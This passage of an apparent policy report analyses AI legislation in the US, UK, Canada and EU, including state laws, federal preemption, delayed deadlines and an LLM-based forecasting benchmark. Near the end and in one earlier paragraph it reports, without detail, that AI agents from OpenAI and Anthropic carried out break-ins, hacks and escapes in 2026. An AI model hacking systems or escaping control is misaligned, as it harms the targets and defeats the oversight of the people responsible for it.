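Anthropic's draft resembles the FRONTIER Act but gives the government less power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. A judge is harder for companies to lobby than a cabinet member, but a court case takes time, and the government would still have to choose to bring it. The draft is more specific than OpenAI's call for mandatory rules, although Anthropic has so far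 shared it only privately with members of Congress.

Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require providers of high-risk systems to undergo audits for discrimination against political views, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. This requirement is hard to place on a scale from lax to strict regulation. A senator might support these audits and oppose safety testing, or the reverse, so a bill containing both could attract a majority that neither would get alone, or it could lose both groups.

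### Attaching AI rules to bills that have to pass

Congress can put an AI provision into a bill that the president badly needs, such as the annual defence authorisation or a law funding the government. He cannot veto only the AI part. In the example, suppose the president, whose position is 2, wants the defence bill enough to accept an AI rule up to three points from his position. The limit would then be 5, compared with 4 for a separate bill.

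Presidents sometimes veto such bills anyway. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the defence authorisation bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields online platforms from liability. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. Many Republicans who would not have defied him over technology policy voted to override his veto of a defence bill.

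The main AI provisions proposed for the defence bill in late 2026 concerned chip exports. One would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that both the Republican Speaker and the House Democratic leader supported adding chip restrictions. These restrictions would limit what Nvidia can sell abroad but would not impose safety duties on American developers. Safety rules would need similar support, because party leaders and committee members negotiate the final text and can drop a provision that endangers the rest of the bill.

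Opponents of regulation can use the same method, and they tried to add limits on state AI laws to the previous year's defence bill. Funding bills can also weaken or strengthen existing policy without creating new duties. Jones Walker points out that Congress could use them to pay for more technical staff at NIST or to restrict federal lawsuits against state AI laws.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

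People who want stricter rules disagreed about the chances of getting them. The L.A. Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far but predicted that it would be hard to pass without being weakened. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley who wants rules on catastrophic risk, was more hopeful. He told Saxena that Congress could move quickly on disclosure and outside audits because large developers and safety advocates both supported them.

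Law firms advising companies mostly expected investigations and narrow laws. Jones Walker considered security standards for AI agents perhaps the most promising subject, because they use familiar ideas such as access controls and activity logs. The forecast in the National Law Review gave the best odds to children's online safety and chip exports. According to the forecast, frontier safety bills were also likely to gain real momentum, but vetoes, filibusters and Democratic divisions could keep many proposals from becoming law before the 2028 election cycle. A poor Republican result in the midterms, it added, might make the administration more willing to compromise.

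Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, drew a more optimistic conclusion from the veto in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. He argued that because a bill has to survive the veto, Congress has an opening for light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

Londono's outcome resembles the one in the worked example, where a majority that wants 7 settles for 4 because 4 is better than 2. The example doesn't explain gridlock, which may happen because Democrats prefer to wait for a new president or because disputes over state laws divide legislators who agree on safety testing. Trahan's negotiations with Obernolte should help show which forecast is right. A modest bipartisan law becomes more likely if he accepts her revision, but if the House passes the revision with Democratic votes alone, its supporters are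 probably preparing for 2028.

### Britain and Canada

Britain has far fewer veto players. Labour won more than 400 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024, after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The House of Lords can usually delay a bill by only about a year, and no president can veto it. Yet more than two years after the election, the government had not introduced the promised bill.

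In Tsebelis's terms, the British cabinet was almost the only veto player, and it no longer wanted to act. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. The cabinet also controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so its party's MPs had little opportunity to force a vote. Having few veto players lets a government act if it wants to, but does not ensure that it will still want to after making a promise.

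Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. Justin Trudeau's Liberals lacked a majority, but the New Democrats kept them in office under an agreement that lasted until September 2024. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills with it. The Liberals won the next election, but their new AI minister said Canada would put less emphasis on regulation.

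The Canadian government had about two and a half years to pass its bill and, for most of that time, an ally with enough votes. It probably slowed the bill by combining AI with a disputed privacy reform and by leaving the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. American bills face a similar deadline. If the FRONTIER Act is not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

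A large majority also makes laws easier to repeal. If Labour did pass an AI law, a later government with its own majority could repeal it without the opposition's support. Developers therefore have reason to take a British minister's threat to legislate more seriously than an American senator's, provided the cabinet still supports legislating. But they have less reason to expect a British law to survive a change of government than an American one.

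### Simulating politicians with GPS-Bench

Pivot models take politicians' positions as given. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive them from incentives by having language models play politicians, voters, companies and other groups. Each simulated participant weighs re-election, party success, the economy, national security and AI safety, usually giving safety little weight. It then rates a proposed measure from −2 to +2 and states how much AI matters to it. A simulated government weights these responses by electoral power and estimates the chance that the measure is adopted.

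Le and colleagues tested the method on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, described in neutral terms. It got 77% right overall, with 95% right on the easy cases and 66% on the hard ones. With so few decisions, a standard 95% confidence interval for the overall score runs from about 63% to 87%. A version in which public concern and other conditions changed over time got 15 of 17 decisions right.

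The language models may have reproduced some of these outcomes from their training data. To check, Le and colleagues invented eight cases, and the simulation gave the intended answer in all eight. They also reversed the main incentive in five real cases, and the prediction reversed each time. These results suggest that the simulation responds to incentives, but they don't show that real politicians respond in the same way, because the researchers designed the cases around those incentives.

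The simulation also estimated the chances of two future measures, a licence for training frontier models and a lighter duty to report large training runs.

| Conditions | Licence | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a minor issue | 8% | 18% |
| After an AI attack on the power grid | 82% | 82% |
| High unemployment blamed on AI | 72% | 72% |
| Shrinking economy, with AI seen as a source of growth | 8% | 72% |
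| Before an election | 18% | 62% |

Le and colleagues call these scenario estimates, not empirical predictions. The jump from 8% to 82% looks too large for the United States in 2027, because the simulation includes pressures on the government but not votes in the Senate. If a licence stood at 8 on the earlier scale, an accident would have to move the override pivot from 3 to 5 before Congress could pass it over a veto. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 increased the pressure on Congress but had not produced a federal law by early December. But they were far less serious than an attack on the grid, so they are only a weak test of the estimate.

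Le and colleagues regard the 48-decision test as superseded by a larger one that uses real bills and official records. They score it by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on measures that passed and measures that failed, so guessing scores about 50%. The new system scored 80% when given a description of the measure and 89% when also given a list of the events leading up to it. But predicting from the jurisdiction alone scored 86%. Most of the system's apparent skill may therefore come from knowing that some governments adopt far more of their proposals than others.

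The US Congress passes very few AI bills. Of the 558 AI-related federal bills that Le and colleagues found in the records since 2015, 14 (2.5%) became law. A forecaster who always predicted failure would be right 97.5% of the time but would miss all 14 laws. The count may understate how much AI legislation Congress passes, since a provision copied into a defence bill can become law while the original bill counts as a failure.

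A fair test requires outcomes that could not have been in the language models' training data. A new law is known immediately, but a bill counts as failed only when its legislature adjourns, so Le and colleagues had only three recent failures: one vetoed state bill and two withdrawn international measures. They have recorded 68 more predictions and plan to score them after the current Congress ends in January.

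## State laws and the federal power to override them

American states pass AI laws far more often than Congress does. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, and 131 (about 12%) became law. The count is from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress has enacted 2.5% of its AI-related bills since 2015. The two counts may define an AI bill differently, but the gap is wide. Developers therefore have reason to take a state's threat to legislate more seriously than a senator's threat.

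A law in one large state can set a de facto national standard. California's SB 1047 would have done so because developers sell the same models across the country (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill that the tech industry called*). But Congress can override a state law, and a court can strike it down if it violates the Constitution, so developers have to judge both whether a state bill will pass and whether the law will survive.

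### What the threat of a state penalty is worth

The expected penalty for a violation is the fine multiplied by three probabilities: that Congress leaves the law alone, that the law survives in court, and that the state discovers the violation and wins its case. Suppose these are 80%, 90% and 50%, and the fine is $1 million, the most that California's current law allows for one violation. The expected penalty is then

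0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $360,000.

With these invented probabilities, a developer would write a safety report that cost $200,000. It would not postpone a release to finish its risk assessment if the delay cost $5 million, unless it feared damage to its reputation or expected fines for many violations at once.

For a law with small fines, the risk of preemption is a secondary weakness. If the law were certain to survive, the expected penalty would rise only to $500,000, whereas raising the fine to $50 million would increase the expected penalty to $18 million even if the law's survival remained in doubt.

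The risk matters more when a law requires large spending in advance. A developer can stop writing annual reports if the law is overridden, but it can't recover the cost of a new secure facility. It would therefore want to wait for the courts to rule before building one.

### California's veto and second attempt

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a developer would have had to adopt safety protocols before training and be able to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have had to hire an outside auditor. If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing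 used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

Technology companies lobbied intensely against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people used the models. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. His message gave developers some reason to expect another bill.

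Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of academics and policy experts, and SB 53 put some of its recommendations into law in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a risk summary with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger.

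The committee lists changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while CCIA, TechNet and the state chamber of commerce said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it.

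Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models. SB 53 has the same limit, though it partly addresses his objection by requiring a yearly review of its definitions. The duties and penalties changed more, so those changes probably mattered more to his decision to sign than one would expect from his veto message.

SB 53 gives some legal force to the voluntary commitments discussed earlier, because it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and lets the attorney general sue those that don't. However, a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A promise to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, would therefore bind a company only until it published a replacement.

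Two other Californian bills carried over into the 2026 session dealt with the outside checks dropped from SB 53. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence. Neither bill would have made audits compulsory. SB 813 relied on legal protection rather than fines to encourage certification, so developers who expected few lawsuits would have had little reason to seek it.

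### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with stronger terms than California's SB 53. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied for changes, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing much of the text with language from SB 53. She signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban on release and cut the fines.

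| Version | Could the law stop a release? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 before its last amendments | No | $10 million |
| SB 53 as signed | No | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as passed | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as signed | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York kept some stricter terms. Developers there have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and an office in New York's financial regulator will oversee them.

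Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says the AI laws of Illinois, California, New York, Colorado and Texas will probably remain the standard companies have to meet.

The governors of California and New York had more influence over the final terms of their states' AI bills than the pivotal legislators. California's Senate had approved an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. A company that could not stop these bills in the legislature could still try to persuade the governor, and each governor had a large technology or financial industry to protect.

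Similar laws in several states are harder to remove through the courts than a law in one state. Suppose three states each have a frontier law, and each law has a 20% chance of being struck down. If the cases were independent, the chance of losing all three would be under 1%, and a developer that follows one policy nationwide would still have to comply with any law that was upheld. In practice, the outcomes would be correlated, because the laws share much of their wording and the Supreme Court could settle the cases together. A federal statute could also override all three laws at once.

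### Federal attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress first tried to block state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium. They attached it to a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so opponents could not filibuster it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, since senators had little reason to defend a provision certain to fail. But supporters evidently lacked even 50 votes.

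Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband programme. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the task force would argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, or are otherwise illegal.

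An executive order by itself cannot override a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the laws on airlines and car emissions, in which Congress expressly limited state powers. The AI task force has no comparable statute, so it has to win in court. The threat of losing broadband money does not depend on a court victory, though it should matter least to rich states like California.

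The administration tried twice more in 2026 to override state AI laws. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement declaring that federal regulation preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

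The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and, in exchange, barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quickly complained that the federal duties did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have preempted state law more narrowly, by barring states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still have regulated the companies that use AI and protected children.

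### What the lawsuits have settled

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over a law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and health care. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by forcing the company to change its Grok model's output. It also argued that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states, which courts may forbid under the Constitution's commerce clause.

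The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law required unlawful discrimination. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to suspend the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. While that agreement held, xAI could expect no penalty, even though no judge had found the law invalid.

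No court ruled on the original law. In May the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it removed important safety and testing requirements. xAI's lawsuit may have sped up the change, but Colorado had postponed the original law before xAI sued.

In July xAI also sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that turn photographs of real people into nude images. Violations carry penalties of up to $500,000 each. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). On 4 September a district judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). By 2 October an appeals court had temporarily blocked the law (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring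 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

Minnesota's ban had passed almost unanimously, so wide support does not protect a law from suspension. But neither case is much of a guide to how the frontier laws would fare. SB 53 requires documents from developers and does not dictate what their models may produce. A developer could still argue that compulsory publication violates its freedom of speech, as xAI argued about Colorado's disclosure rules, though courts usually give states more latitude to make companies disclose facts about their own products. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still treated it as an open question whether the task force or the commission would win a ruling on preemption before Congress passed a statute.

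### One national rule or several state rules

Supporters of preemption want developers to face one set of duties that they can plan for. At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, said that companies can face conflicting duties, because some online safety laws require them to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also warned that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state.

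These complaints apply less to the frontier laws. California and New York set different reporting deadlines, but a developer can meet both by reporting every incident to both states within 72 hours. SB 53 also exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its heavier duties. The problem could grow if one state required tests that another state's law discouraged, or if dozens of states required their own audits.

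CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate concerns state AI laws in general, and most state AI bills in 2025 dealt with subjects such as deepfakes and chatbot disclosure. Preempting only the rules on frontier developers would leave most state AI laws in place and should save much less.

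The argument for national rules on catastrophic risk is stronger, because a cyberattack by an AI system can harm people in every state, and federal agencies have classified information and technical staff that states lack. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, said in the debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. California applies a version of this argument within the state, since SB 53 overrides city and county rules on the same subject.

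Opponents of preemption object mainly to losing existing rules before they have a reliable replacement. Fiefia described three years as "a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Opponents of preemption can still support federal law. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to adopt a comprehensive framework immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

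### Which side has to move first

Both sides could gain from replacing state laws with a federal law and still fail to agree. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better. They treat developers as a single group, although Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows that developers' positions differ.

| Rules in force | Safety advocates get | Developers get |
|---|---|---|
| State laws only | 3 | −4 |
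| Federal law only | 5 | −3 |
| Both | 6 | −6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the state laws with a federal law would benefit both sides. But if Congress removes the state laws first, developers get 0 and would drop to −3 if the federal law followed, so they then have reason to block it, whatever they promised earlier. This is time inconsistency again, with developers and their allies in Congress making the promise. Advocates should agree to remove the state laws first only if they think the federal law has more than a 60% chance of following, because a 60% chance of getting 5 from the federal law is worth the same as the 3 they get from the state laws (0.6 × 5 = 3).

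If Congress passes the federal law first and leaves the state laws in place, advocates get a payoff of 6. Giving up the state laws would then reduce their payoff to 5, so developers have no reason to believe that advocates will give them up.

Putting preemption and federal duties in one bill solves much of the problem, but the two may not take effect together. A developer can rely on preemption in court from the first day, while the federal duties protect nobody unless an agency enforces them. Advocates therefore need to be at least 60% confident that the duties will be enforced, and the Trump administration would be responsible for enforcement until January 2029.

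Congress could reduce the risk by delaying preemption until the federal duties are in force, or by making it lapse if the agency misses its deadlines. The three-year limit in the June draft would have returned power to the states, but developers could have trained several generations of models by then.

SB 53 contains a small example of a state concession that depends on the federal government acting first. California may designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as its own, and developers can then comply with the federal rule instead. If the federal rule no longer meets that standard, the state must revoke the designation. The arrangement covers only incident reporting, and developers would still depend on California's judgement of what is strict enough.

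### Preemption after the midterms

Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, outlined on 19 November, would make the federal law a floor that overrides only weaker state laws. This would remove most of the advocates' risk, but also much of what developers would gain from the exchange. In the example, it moves the outcome towards both sets of rules applying, which is the worst outcome for developers. It may also lead to lawsuits over which law is more protective, for instance if a state requires faster incident reports but weaker audits.

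According to National Law Review, Congress is far less likely to preempt state laws since the elections, because most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. The filibuster also protects state laws from a bill to override them. Trump can veto a federal minimum that he considers too strict, but the veto would leave existing state laws in force. His administration's remaining options are lawsuits, pressure through federal funding, and persuading Congress to add preemption to a bill that has to pass.

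Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, so more state laws may follow. Developers would then be more willing to accept a federal law in exchange for preemption, but advocates would have more to lose. If state laws became worth 4 to advocates instead of 3, advocates would need to be 80% confident of getting the federal law, up from 60%, before giving up the state laws.

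## How adopted rules are repealed, postponed or left unenforced

Even without preemption, a developer can escape a rule that has already become law if the government that adopted it repeals it, postpones it or never collects the fines. A developer that expects any of these has less reason to comply, because it usually pays for staff, secure facilities and testing procedures at the start and avoids penalties only over the following years.

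### What expected repeal does to compliance

Suppose a developer that ignores a rule can expect to pay f a year in penalties, and that the rule survives each year with probability 1 − q. The developer cares less about later years, so it multiplies each further year by a discount factor d. The penalties it avoids by complying are then worth

f + f·d(1 − q) + f·d²(1 − q)² + … = f / (1 − d(1 − q)).

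The table uses invented values of f = 10 and d = 0.9.

| Chance of repeal each year (q) | Value of avoided penalties | Does a compliance investment of 40 pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | Yes |
| 25% | about 31 | No |
| 50% | about 18 | No |

The investment stops being profitable once q, the annual chance of repeal, exceeds about 17%. A rule with that chance of repeal would still last six years on average, so a developer can have good financial reasons to ignore a rule that will probably outlast several of its models.

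The formula spreads the risk of repeal evenly over the years, but in the United States most of it falls when a new president takes office. Suppose the rule is certain to last three yearly penalties, then faces one change of government, and becomes permanent if it survives. The investment of 40 is then worthwhile unless the chance of repeal is above 82%. If the rule is certain to last only one yearly penalty before the change, that threshold falls to 67%. Developers should therefore take a rule adopted in a president's first year more seriously than the same rule adopted in the last year.

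### The repeal of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about it, describe how they protected the model weights and share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

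Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The reporting duties lapsed, and nothing replaced them. Three days later, Trump ordered agencies to review everything they had done under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He would have needed Congress to repeal a statute with the same content.

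Work that agencies had already finished lasted longer. NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI stayed available to companies that wanted it. The rules on how federal agencies use AI stayed in force until April 2025, when the White House budget office replaced them. The new version kept each agency's chief AI officer and required safeguards for high-impact uses. Some duties on officials therefore outlasted the duties on developers. One plausible reason is that agencies needed procedures for buying and using AI, whichever party was in power.

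Developers had plenty of warning, since Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel the order and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise. But the warning probably did little to discourage compliance, because writing a report takes little effort and the order did not require developers to make their models safer or more secure. The repeal mainly deprived the government of information. A later president could demand the same reports if Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act.

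### From safety institute to standards centre

The US AI Safety Institute continued after the repeal, but its role changed. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop testing methods. It had no power to compel anyone, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their new models before and after release.

The institute's first director left in February 2025, and in June the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to work with companies on voluntary tests for cyber and biological risks. The institute had been founded partly to work with foreign safety institutes, but its new tasks, as Kraus notes, included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Congress had no say in the change, because the department had created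 the institute without a statute.

Britain changed its institute in a similar way in February 2025, seven months after Labour replaced the Conservative government that had founded it. It replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and, according to Kraus, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although it had promised in 2023 to study bias. Both countries kept some testing, so a later government that wants stricter rules will have trained staff and working relationships with developers, which take years to build. But the American institute did not become a regulator, so any developer that prepared for this in 2024 did so needlessly.

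### Why a deadline can fail because people expect it to

A government can also keep a rule but postpone it. Whether a deadline holds depends partly on what companies expect, because a regulator will hesitate to enforce a rule that few companies are ready to follow. The payoffs below are invented and cover only the period up to the original deadline.

| Company's choice | Deadline holds | Deadline moves |
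|---|---|---|
| Prepares | −4 | −4 |
| Waits | −10 | 0 |

Preparing costs 4 either way, while waiting costs 10, but only if the deadline holds, so a company does better to prepare if it thinks the deadline has more than a 40% chance of holding. Suppose the regulator keeps the deadline when at least half of the companies are ready and postpones it otherwise. No single company can then change the outcome, which depends on what companies expect: the deadline holds if they expect it to, because they prepare, and is postponed if they expect a postponement, because they wait.

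The regulator can say that the deadline is firm, but it could say this whether or not it was true. Finishing its own preparations does more to make the deadline credible. If technical standards are missing and companies have to guess what the rule requires, preparing might cost them 8 instead of 4. They would then need to be 80% sure that the deadline would hold before preparing was worthwhile, and the regulator's lateness would give them reason to doubt it.

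### How the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for hiring, credit decisions and border control, and safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for the safety components. Companies that follow harmonised standards, which are technical documents written by European standards bodies, are legally presumed to comply.

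Public authorities and standards bodies fell behind first. Member states had to name their enforcement authorities by 2 August 2025, but six weeks later Ireland was one of the few countries that were fully ready, according to Euronews' *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* (2025). The Commission then missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that this was the second deadline the Commission had missed. The standards were also late.

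In July 2025, before most of this was known, more than 45 companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French developer Mistral AI, asked for a two-year delay. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that they found the guidelines unclear and complained that a code of practice for general-purpose models was late and went beyond the law. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause, and Kraus adds that the Trump administration lobbied against putting the Act into effect. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause."

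Four months later the European Commission proposed a postponement, explaining that missing standards, guidance and national authorities would raise the cost of compliance and slow innovation. It wanted the high-risk duties to start only once standards or other support tools were available, with final dates after which the duties would apply regardless.

Parliament and the Council dropped that link and made the final dates the starting dates. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

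Fixed dates are more credible than dates tied to standards. Under the Commission's version, anyone who could delay the standards could have delayed the law, and engineers from the affected companies help write those standards. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the drafting more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). However, the legislators who set the new dates can change them, as they changed the old ones.

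The delay will have some permanent effects. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date of December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The sixteen-month delay therefore exempts more systems and gives companies a reason to launch products shortly before the deadline.

The postponement fits the second outcome of the game, in which companies doubt the deadline and it is postponed. But in the game the companies fail to prepare, whereas in Europe public authorities and standards bodies were responsible for much of the failure to prepare. The Commission could also have written "common specifications" itself, which the Act allows when standards are late, but MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that officials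 told lawmakers they were not considering mandatory ones.

### The duties on general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties that matter most to developers of advanced models. Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies with the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

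The maximum European fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53. Even a 1% chance of that European fine has an expected cost of €6 million, so a developer might take the European rule more seriously even if it thought enforcement unlikely.

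Companies had criticized both sets of duties in 2025, but only the high-risk duties were postponed. The general-purpose rules were easier to apply because they cover far fewer companies, a single office enforces them, and the code of practice explaining how to comply came out in July 2025, just before the duties began. Developers also had a year to adjust before anyone could fine them. Politics may also explain the difference. The high-risk rules affect European manufacturers such as Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, while the heaviest general-purpose duties fall mainly on American developers, who have less influence over European governments.

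### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office is small for the work it has to do. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reported that the Commission announced 38 more staff just before enforcement began. The Commission also opened a channel for employees to report violations confidentially.

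The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but this must be too late, because Borak (2026) had reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

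Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The duty to publish had applied for a year by then. Evidently many companies did nothing while nobody could fine them, but we would need to know how many did comply to judge how common this was.

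The summer's hacking incidents were the office's first serious test. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) reports that the two companies had told the Commission about the incidents before going public. On 11 September Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

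In October the EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

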